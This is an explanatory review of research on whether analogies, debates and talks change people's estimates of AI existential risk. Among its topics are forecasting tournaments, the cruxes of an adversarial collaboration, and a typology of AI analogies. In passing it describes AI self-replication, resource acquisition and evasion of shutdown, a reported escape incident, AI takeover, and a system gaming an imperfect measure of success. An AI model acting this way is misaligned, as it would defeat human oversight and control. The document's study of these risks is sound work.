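Asking people the same questions before and after they read can greatly reduce the sample a study needs. Much of the variation in experts' answers comes from disagreements they had long before the study. If one expert starts at 5 and another at 1, that difference makes it harder to see that the passage moved each of them by a fifth of a point. Adjusting for the first answers leaves only the variation that those answers can't predict. If the first and second answers have a correlation of ρ, the required sample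 shrinks to 1 − ρ² of its original size. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 36%.

| Correlation between first and second answers | Smallest detectable *d* with 22 per group | People per group to detect *d* = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (or no first answer) | 0.85 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 600 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 290 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 150 |

Field collected earlier answers, but even if they had a correlation of 0.9 with the later ones, his survey would usually have failed to detect an effect of *d* = 0.14. Adjusting for earlier answers also doesn't replace a control group, because it removes only the differences that already existed between people.

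### Before and after a talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports measurements taken before and after a talk, with no control group. At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. The speaker and the moderator wrote the study themselves, and Soares had an obvious interest in showing that his talk worked.

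About 180 people attended, and the researchers matched the answers of 89 who completed both surveys. These people were already worried before the event. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey said 5%, but that question didn't include the assumption. Of the 35 people at Harvard who changed their answer, 29 raised their estimate. Whether people changed their answer depended on how much they had previously heard or read about the subject.

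| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern makes sense, because someone who has spent years on the arguments won't hear much new in an hour. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may also have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the claim that language models might understand human values well because they learn from human writing.

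Ten experts is a small sample, however. Only two of them moved, both down, and if each direction were equally likely, two movers would both go down a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). The absence of upward moves isn't strong evidence either. If each expert had a 22% chance of moving up, the same as people who had read a great deal, about 8% of groups of ten would still have no upward moves.

It also isn't clear who these experts were. They rated their familiarity with arguments about existential risk, not their experience in machine learning, so a well-read retired lawyer could qualify while an engineer who trains AI models might not. Because they gave these ratings only after the event, a person who had just changed her mind might have decided that she hadn't known much about the subject before. This would exaggerate the link between being a newcomer and being persuaded.

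Some of the changes fit the definitions of entrenchment and polarisation. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 out of 5, and it also rose among people whose estimates hadn't changed. Before the event, people who knew a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to everyone else's. Afterwards, they tended to give lower estimates than newcomers did.

Part of the upward shift may have other explanations. People who have just listened to a speaker may want to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll, and those who disliked the talk may have left without filling in the second survey. Kestin and Soares also can't separate the effect of any analogy Soares used from the effects of his other arguments and of hearing him in person.

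### Testing an analogy on experts

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* reports how 28 machine learning researchers in 2022 rated eight introductions to AI safety, some of which contain analogies. Russell's essay, which opens with the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissing atomic power the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, came fifth. Cotra's essay, the source of Wilson's story about the child, came seventh. The researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field and often complained about philosophical approaches and a lack of empirical evidence.

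Cotra's essay and the talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which came last, were also among the most direct about existential risk, so experts may have disliked that directness rather than the analogies. The participants knew who had written each text and read the texts in a set order. They rated how much they liked and agreed with each one and how informative it was, but nobody measured whether their views had changed, which can happen even when a reader dislikes a text.

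Every trial on experts has compared whole texts or recorded reactions to a whole event. Nobody appears to have given AI experts the same argument with and without its analogy.

The second species argument would be a good one to test first. Half of the experts could read it as AI Impacts wrote it. The other half could read a version without the analogy: any group with far better cognitive and coordination abilities tends to gain control over others, AI will have such abilities, and AI will therefore gain control over humans. If the experts gave answers before and after reading, and the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.8, the comparison would need about 580 experts to detect the average effect of a metaphor. A third group that read about something else would show whether either version changed experts' views.

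The plain version would have its own weakness, because it would leave out human dominance over animals, which is also the main evidence for its general claim. If experts found this version less convincing, the reason might be the missing evidence rather than the missing comparison. The researchers could deal with this by describing the animal case as a historical fact in both versions and drawing the parallel with AI in only one.

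## Long debates between experts, and what experts say changed their minds

In most trials on experts, participants read for a few minutes or attended an hour-long talk. People may need longer to change a considered view. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict rare and distant events, has twice asked people who disagree about AI to debate it over weeks or months. Neither project tested analogies directly, but the second recorded what participants said to each other and what they thought would change their minds.

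### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar says involved 169 forecasters. Roughly half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. The rest were specialists in AI and other possible threats to humanity. They made forecasts alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The organisers gave them incentives to forecast accurately and to share persuasive arguments.

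For the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| Median estimate of the risk from AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts also gave higher estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was widest for AI. The two groups were much closer on what AI would do in the next few years. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

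Critics thought the tournament hadn't been a fair test of the arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months spent discussing it alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb it. Peter McCluskey, a participant, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. If they were right, a longer debate about AI alone, with better advocates, should have produced more agreement.

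### Eight weeks on one question

The institute tried this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change each side's mind.

The participants were 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the participants argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls with members of the other group.

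The sceptics were exposed to more of the other side's case than the concerned participants were. They read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
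|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the two groups' median forecasts shrank by about five percentage points, nearly all because the concerned group's median fell. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error.

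Little of even this modest convergence came from the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention to AI. Three of the six concerned participants who moved said the response from policymakers and the public had reassured them. One of them lowered their forecast from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. The project had no control group, so nobody knows how far similar people would have moved that spring without the debate.

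The definition of an existential catastrophe was also much narrower than in most discussions of P(doom). It covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive would not have counted. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they now thought such a takeover more likely than extinction, so the change doesn't necessarily reflect more optimism about AI. But the narrow definition doesn't explain the whole dispute. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were 32% and 1%.

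The results don't look like polarisation, since neither group moved away from the other. But the published results cover only the forecasts, so they can't rule out that people became more entrenched by growing more confident in their views.

### Did they understand each other?

At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Both groups described their opponents' case roughly as the opponents did. Concerned participants knew, for example, that the sceptics distrusted long chains of theory and thought killing every human would be very hard. Sceptics could explain why AI systems with different goals might all resist shutdown.

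The sceptics' version of the concerned group's list of arguments left out at least one of them. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that it lacked the first argument on the list, which was that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own main argument was the reverse, that many things have to go wrong for humanity to die out. One concerned participant described the two styles as "default-failure" and "default-success". In both, a person multiplies several probabilities together and gets a small number, which is the chance of survival under default-failure and the chance of extinction under default-success.

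So the sceptics may have understood each of the opposing arguments without seeing the framework that connected them. An analogy might convey that framework well. But misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason for a disagreement that persisted through 80 hours of work.

### How to score a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, nearly all about events before 2030. The organisers turned the most promising ones into precise questions. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think about AI risk if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues used these numbers to work out what each participant would think if the event didn't happen.

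An event makes a poor crux if it almost certainly won't happen or if it would change nobody's mind. The score therefore weights the size of each possible change in belief by its probability.

The crux that did most to bring the groups together was whether ARC Evals or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. ARC Evals, now called METR, tests models for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scoring with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

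| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current forecast of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Forecast if the evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

Yael has a 31.5% chance of moving up by 7.6 points and a 68.5% chance of moving down by 3.5. The average size of the move is

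0.315 × 7.6 + 0.685 × 3.5 ≈ 4.8 points.

The same sum for Blake gives less than a hundredth of a point.

To see whether the crux would bring them together, Rosenberg and colleagues first combine the two estimates of its probability. They take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 22%. The expected gap is then

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points,

or about one point less than now. Their own measure is logarithmic, so that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than a move from 15% to 18%. On that measure the crux removes 5.35% of the disagreement. This is the source of the headline finding that one of the best cruxes would close about 5% of the gap.

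If the evaluators find the abilities, the gap between Blake's and Yael's forecasts grows in percentage points, because Yael's rises much more than Blake's. The gap shrinks only if they find nothing and Yael's forecast falls a little.

Yael herself shouldn't expect even that much convergence. With her own 31.5% in place of the combined figure, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as now. This would be true in other cases too, because someone who expects to be less worried in 2030, on average, should already be less worried. The predicted convergence comes from giving some weight to Blake's view that the evaluators probably won't find anything.

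### What would move each side

The table gives the median answers for six cruxes. Without any new information, the median forecast was about 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: forecast if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: forecast if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
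| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger than the first | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to the problem of aligning AI with human goals | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

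A demonstration of dangerous abilities would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem would cut the median concerned forecast from about 25% to 2% and leave the sceptics' forecast unchanged. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would respond to real demonstrations. If that is right, an analogy is unlikely to persuade this kind of sceptic, because it offers a reason to expect something that nobody has yet observed.

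Each group's most informative crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. A change of mind among superforecasters would move the sceptics, while one among safety researchers would move the concerned group but not the median sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of good new evidence, so participants probably weren't planning to copy their peers.

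These conditional forecasts are shaky. Participants answered the question about escalating disasters twice, spending about ten minutes on it the first time and about an hour the second. The first time, the median concerned participant would have gone up to 37% if the disasters happened. The second time, the median was 17%, which is below where the group started. Perhaps they had thought of the public reaction to the smaller disaster, but a forecast that changes direction with more thought isn't a settled opinion.

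The condition for one crux, the mathematical question, looks met, although no panel appears to have ruled on it yet. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or an unsolved problem on David Hilbert's list or the Millennium Prize list. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The crux resolves only if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers decides that prompts to an AI produced the key pieces of the solution. The panel would have to consider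 Alpöge's own contribution, because he says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The sceptics had thought a positive answer twice as likely as the concerned group did. Neither group expected one to affect the risk of catastrophe much, and the concerned group's median forecast of that risk was slightly lower with a positive answer (20%) than without one (about 24%). If the panel does give a positive answer, the institute could ask the same 22 people for new forecasts and see whether they change as little as expected.

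The question about evaluators is harder to answer. The Hugging Face incident involved the sort of behaviour the crux describes, but an escape is not enough by itself, because the crux requires an evaluation project to conclude that models have all three abilities.

### Slow change and cleverer species

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to assumptions that go beyond AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes human extinction within decades look very unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals that humans wiped out on most continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was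 that AI will kill everyone or that humans will go on living safely alongside something cleverer than they are.

Both starting points are reference classes, and the second is also an analogy from humans to AI. Participants on both sides used it. Teshi, a concerned participant, argued that AI's aims would come to shape the planet, just as humans now shape most of its surface more than other mammals do. Blake, a sceptic, replied to a similar argument by asking who had ever tried to drive cockroaches to extinction. People kill the ones in their kitchens and leave the rest alone, so Blake saw no reason to think an AI would hunt down every last human. Another sceptic pointed out that predators choose their fights carefully because violence can harm the attacker too.

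Answers to one question suggest that many sceptics didn't reject the comparison outright. Rosenberg and colleagues asked in what year, if ever, AI's power over humans would match the power people held over other animals in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics said never, but most of the others evidently expected humans to end up in the position of the other animals, a few centuries later than the concerned group did.

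The gap also narrows over longer periods. The concerned group gave a median 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human wellbeing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 years. This suggests that the groups disagree less about whether the species analogy applies than about when it starts to apply, though people who give similar probabilities to a list of outcomes may have different outcomes in mind.

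The project contains one reported change of mind that involves this analogy. A concerned participant lowered his or her forecast after getting a better understanding of how often other species had gone extinct since humans arose. Someone who hears only that humans wiped out the mammoths may well think extinction is the normal result of meeting a cleverer species. Counting the species that survived turns the comparison into a reference class with an extinction rate, which in this case was reassuring. This is one person out of 22, but the analogy did change an expert's forecast, and it made the expert less concerned even though the concerned side is the one that relies on it.

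Otherwise the participants kept both their analogies and their views. The organisers had chosen them for those views, so the project can't show whether the analogies or the views came first.

### What the lack of movement means

Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about what to conclude. One suggested that the concerned group relied on theory because of the position it had to defend. Nobody has ever built a superintelligent AI, so a sceptic only has to cite the historical record, while someone who expects a break with that record has to explain why it will happen. On this view, the difference in style is weak evidence of how either group thinks in general.

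Another reader accepted the explanation but didn't think it helped. He argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them. In his view, if such an argument can't move a group of clever people with good forecasting records even to 1% or 2%, that is strong evidence it isn't good enough. He added that safety researchers have more at stake, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

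The second reader has a point about the burden of proof, but a record of predicting elections and wars a few months ahead doesn't obviously qualify someone to judge events in 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods. A sceptic who says 0.1% when the right answer is 5% also faces little embarrassment, since a catastrophe is unlikely at either probability. The failure to converge also counts against the sceptics' arguments, which were no more persuasive to the other side.

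### What AI researchers told an interviewer

The forecasts show whether people moved but say little about why. The obvious way to find out is to ask them.

Scientists in other fields who have worked with their opponents give mixed answers about whether it changed their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants described some change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. One explained that the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. A debate about analogies would also have a good outcome if both sides learned when AI behaves like a species and when it behaves like an aircraft. But those scientists could run an experiment together, which is difficult for questions about 2100.

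In early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had papers at leading machine learning conferences. Gates put two arguments to them. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and the other was that they will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Maheen Shermohammed and Gates's *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* (2023) reports that the researchers were fairly evenly split on both.

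Many of the objections were about engineering. Researchers said that developers would test systems before releasing them, or would solve the problem as part of their normal work. Some instead compared AI to humans, saying that humans have alignment problems too and society copes with them.

Five or six months later, 51% of the researchers said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are more encouraging than anything in the tournament, but a lasting effect could mean thinking about the subject more often, without any change in P(doom). Respondents also knew that Gates cared about the subject, so some may have answered out of politeness. As with the Harvard talk, nobody knows which part of the conversation had the effect.

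### Hinton, Bengio and the brain

The two best-known changes of mind in the field came in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn that AI might escape human control. Both had done as much as anyone to develop neural networks, the technology behind today's AI.

Hinton left Google that May. He told Cade Metz in the New York Times article *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* (2023) that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He gave fuller reasons to Will Douglas Heaven in MIT Technology Review's *Geoffrey Hinton tells us why he's now scared of the tech he helped build* (2023). For about 40 years he had thought artificial neural networks were a poor imitation of the brain. But the largest language models had at most about one trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the human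 brain, and GPT-4 still seemed to know hundreds of times more than any one person. Hinton inferred that such models might have a better way of learning than the brain does.

He also stressed that identical copies of an AI model can each learn something different and share it almost at once, whereas people have to explain what they learn to each other slowly.

An analogy plays a part in this reasoning. Comparing one trillion connections with 100 trillion only makes sense if connections in a model correspond roughly to connections in a brain. But Hinton had worked with that analogy for his whole career without being alarmed by it, so it can't by itself explain why he changed his mind in 2023. The new factor was the models' performance. They did better in comparison with the brain than he expected, and he then took more seriously a difference between the two that favours machines.

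He used another analogy in the same interview, saying it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't noticed because they speak such good English. He had already changed his mind by then, so he was using the analogy to help other people see what he saw.

Bengio's account is similar. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he writes that he used to think human-level AI was decades to centuries away. After ChatGPT, he revised this to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also says that he hadn't paid enough attention to the possibility of losing control. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), he argues that human-level machine intelligence must be possible because brains are biological machines. This argument supports the claim that such AI can exist, but not any estimate of when it will arrive, which is what he had changed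 his mind about.

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks. He knew the same facts about the brain and saw the same models as they did, but he remained a sceptic, so the analogy and the evidence were not enough to persuade every expert who had both.

### How far to trust these accounts

People often don't know what influenced them, like the students who credited the crime statistics rather than the metaphor. Hinton and Bengio say the performance of AI models changed their minds, which is the kind of reason scientists are expected to have, but an analogy could have influenced them more than they realise.

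Experts may also misremember how their views changed. Some of the students in the libel case recalled their original opinions as closer to their verdicts than they had been, and a researcher looking back on several years of work has far more opportunity to make such mistakes. This is less of a concern with Hinton and Bengio, who gave their reasons within months of changing their minds and whose earlier views are on record.

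People are also poor at predicting what will change their minds. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration mostly said that new AI policies would barely change their forecasts. Within weeks, several had lowered those forecasts because governments were taking AI more seriously. If they could be wrong about this while working on that question, an expert who says that no analogy could change her mind may be wrong too.

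The best-known accounts are also a biased sample. A famous scientist who becomes frightened of his own invention is more likely to be interviewed than a worried researcher who gradually calms down. For each person who, like Hinton, became alarmed, there may be several who found the same models reassuring, and nobody has asked them why they changed their minds.

Records from the adversarial collaboration could be used to study whether analogies changed minds without relying on participants' memories. The forum posts and many of the calls are on record, along with each participant's forecasts at the start and the end. A researcher could mark every analogy and check whether the people who heard or read it responded at the time or mentioned it when they later explained a new forecast. With only 22 participants and so few changes of mind, this would produce a handful of cases, too few for a reliable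 average.

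## The analogies in use and the positions they go with

In the adversarial collaboration, both sides argued from what humans do to other animals, but the concerned side had large extinct mammals in mind and one sceptic had cockroaches. People who write about AI choose from a much wider range. Matthijs Maas, who wrote the Institute for Law & AI's review, sorts its 55 analogies into five categories:

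- essence, or what AI is (a brain, an alien, a black box)
- operation, or how it works (an evolutionary process, autocomplete on steroids)
- relation, or how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave)
- function, or what people use it for (a weapon, a judge, the new electricity)
- impact, or its side effects (a pollutant, a usurper of human decisions)

Two people can use analogies from different categories without disagreeing, since someone might think AI is both as useful as electricity and as hard to understand as an alien. Some entries on the list aren't really analogies. "Driver of global catastrophic or existential risk", for example, states a conclusion without comparing AI to anything.

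The table gives ten common analogies, leaving aside evolution, nuclear weapons and aircraft.

| AI is like | Someone who has said so | What it suggests | Main disanalogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alien species | Stuart Russell | People can't expect to control something more intelligent than they are | Aliens would have a separate history, while AI models learn from human writing |
| A child | Hans Moravec, roboticist | AI is humanity's heir, so being succeeded by it need not be a tragedy | Children are born with human needs and feelings |
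| A tiger cub | Geoffrey Hinton | Good behaviour while it is weak doesn't make it safe later | A tiger's instincts come from evolution, while developers choose how to train an AI |
| Humans, with us as the chimpanzees | Eliezer Yudkowsky | A modest difference in brains can bring an enormous difference in power | Humans pulled ahead partly through language and culture, which AI's rivals already have |
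| Electricity | Andrew Ng, AI researcher | AI will spread to every industry | Electric current has no goals and makes no plans |
| The Industrial Revolution | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Great upheaval will lead to greater prosperity | Steam engines couldn't do the new jobs they created, but AI might |
| An engineered virus | Joe Carlsmith | Once it escapes, it gets harder and harder to contain | A virus needs only a host, while a large AI model needs powerful computers |
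| A tool, such as a toaster | Marc Andreessen, technology investor | A machine won't come alive and decide to kill people | A toaster doesn't carry out long tasks with little supervision |
| A corporation | Ajeya Cotra | A system can pursue goals that the people in it don't share | A corporation's employees can refuse, resign or talk to the press |
| A brain | Yoshua Bengio | Machines can become as intelligent as people | The brain learns from far less data, probably by a different method |

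None of these disanalogies is decisive. Hinton could reply that developers choose how to train an AI but can't be sure what the training produces. He also told CBS News that the "really cute tiger cub" was the best way to understand the situation "emotionally", which suggests he wanted to convey how worried people should feel, not to prove that they should.

The corporation analogy is also used in reverse. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* describes a proposal by the design researchers Murray-Rust, Nicenboim and Lockton that people who build AI should think of corporations as "slow AIs". Most designers have heard complaints about companies that pursue profit regardless of the harm, and can use them to imagine what goes wrong when an algorithm pursues a single target.

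Sometimes the position clearly comes before the analogy. Maas describes lawsuits against the makers of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, in which the plaintiffs call the models "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Critics of the lawsuits prefer to compare a model to an art inspector who measures every painting but doesn't take any. A collage tool may well infringe copyright, whereas an inspector probably doesn't. The plaintiffs' lawyers knew what they had to prove before they chose a comparison. AI researchers are not usually hired to defend one side, so it would be unfair to assume they choose their analogies the same way.

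### Arguments on a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released up to March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, often with scientists and technologists. The researchers used a group of language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI, list the premises behind them and label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. Two people checked 200 of the resulting arguments, and both accepted 196 of them without reservation.

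Koçak and colleagues used the models to find 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one and used the models to identify where the two arguments conflicted. They counted a conflict as a root if it did not depend on another conflict. If each kind of premise caused a proportionate share of disagreement, the two columns below would match.

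| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about how AI will develop and about cause and effect, and much less about current facts or what would be good. Koçak and colleagues summarise the dispute as one between design and emergence. One optimistic argument is that people design AI, so it lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. The most common pessimistic argument, which 12 speakers made, is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no place for humans.

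Analogies to tools and aircraft seem to go with design, and analogies to animals, aliens and evolution with emergence. This is an inference, because the study classified premises and didn't count analogies. Koçak and colleagues also matched the two sides' arguments by hand, so another team might have described the main division differently.

The dispute about jobs is more directly about an analogy. Optimists mostly argued from history, and 17 speakers said that automating routine tasks moves people into more skilled work. Some pessimists replied that AI can do the thinking too, so the pattern won't repeat. Both sides know what happened in the Industrial Revolution but disagree about whether it is still a good guide. Forecasts accounted for 48% of the root conflicts about jobs. Conversations about AI companions involved more disagreement about values and about what counts as a real relationship,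 though there were too few of them to be sure.

One of the study's examples compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy said that keeping a superintelligence safe forever would be like building a perpetual motion machine. LeCun expected people to have AI assistants that block manipulative messages from other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and he pointed out that new technologies have always led to countermeasures. The models found three root conflicts:

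- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether well-behaved AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable
- whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that nobody recovers from

Yampolskiy's comparison to a perpetual motion machine isn't among the conflicts. If this analysis is right, the two men would disagree just as much without it. But the third conflict is about how AI differs from earlier technologies, so analogies had some relevance to the dispute.

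Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers argue as they do, and point out that the reasoning people give in public may not be what led them to their opinions. Yampolskiy might have reached his forecast by thinking about perpetual motion, or he might have thought of the analogy years later while preparing a talk. For 76% of the conclusions, the models also had to fill in at least one unstated premise.

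### The public's own metaphors

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they collected nearly 12,000 usable answers and sorted most of them into 20 groups. Tools and brains were the most common (10% each), followed by search engines (9%), assistants (8%) and robots (8%). About 4% of people compared AI to a child, 2% to an animal, 1% to a god and 0.5% to a thief.

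Some of these metaphors correlated with people's attitudes to AI. Those who called AI a thief trusted it less and were less willing to use it, while those who called it a brain or a god trusted it more. The overall link was modest. Age, gender, race, the date and how much people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphor groups raised this to 15%, and adding scores for how warm, competent and human-like each metaphor was raised it to 21%.

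A person's metaphor often isn't enough to predict their attitude to AI, because people draw different conclusions from the same comparison. Among people who compared AI to an animal, one described teaching a dog to do tricks and another described a tame wolf that might turn dangerous. Members of the public who compared AI to a brain tended to trust AI, but Hinton used that comparison as part of his case for alarm. The survey measured everyday trust in AI and willingness to use it, not P(doom), so someone could score highly on both and still fear a catastrophe.

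Metaphors also changed as chatbots spread. The share that described AI in human terms rose by 34%, and the average warmth score rose by 41%, while the competence score fell by 8%. Experience may explain the change, since someone who chats with an AI every day may start to think of it as a friend or a teacher. But the survey recruited a new sample each month, so it can't show whether any individual switched metaphors.

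Cheng and colleagues say their data can't show whether metaphors affect behaviour. Participants gave their metaphor just before answering the questions about trust, and writing "thief" may have made some of them less trusting.

Nobody seems to have run a similar survey of experts. Making Science Public lists gaps in the research, including how expert and public metaphors differ and the language of AI safety, such as "guardrails" and "alignment".

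### Barnett's case against most AI risk analogies

Matthew Barnett made the best-known case against these comparisons in his 2024 essay *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*. He accepts that an analogy can help explain an idea to someone new to it. But he objects that analogies about AI risk give the audience a detailed picture of how AI will behave, as if the speaker had a credible model to support it, when nobody has defended such a model.

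One of Barnett's examples comes from Cotra, who compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee. The chimpanzee may be charming when young, but it could tear its owners' faces off as an adult, however well they treat it. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee example shows that a carefully raised animal can turn on the people who raised it, but not that AI is likely to do the same. A golden retriever is just as good a guide to how likely that is. He suspects that people choose the animal that fits the conclusion they want.

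Barnett objects to the alien analogy for a similar reason. He says that AI systems, unlike aliens, will be created within human society, learn from human writing and do jobs that people have designed for them. He also says that developers will inspect them and keep the ones that behave well.

This description may remind readers of bringing up a child. If it does, Barnett has replaced a frightening analogy with a comforting one. He could answer that each of his statements is literally about AI and that anyone can check it. That is fair, but he himself complained that a speaker can leave people with a false picture without asserting it. A reader who thinks of children will probably also assume that AI will absorb the values of the society it grows up in, which is one of the main things in dispute.

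Abstract arguments are also hard to follow without examples. One such argument is that a system trained on an imperfect measure of success may pursue the measure at the expense of what its designers wanted. Most people will understand this sooner if they hear about a hospital that turns away difficult patients to meet its waiting-time target. The laboratory studies support this reply, since stories often helped students solve a problem. But it only defends analogies as explanations, which Barnett allows, and the hospital example doesn't show how often AI systems will have the problem.

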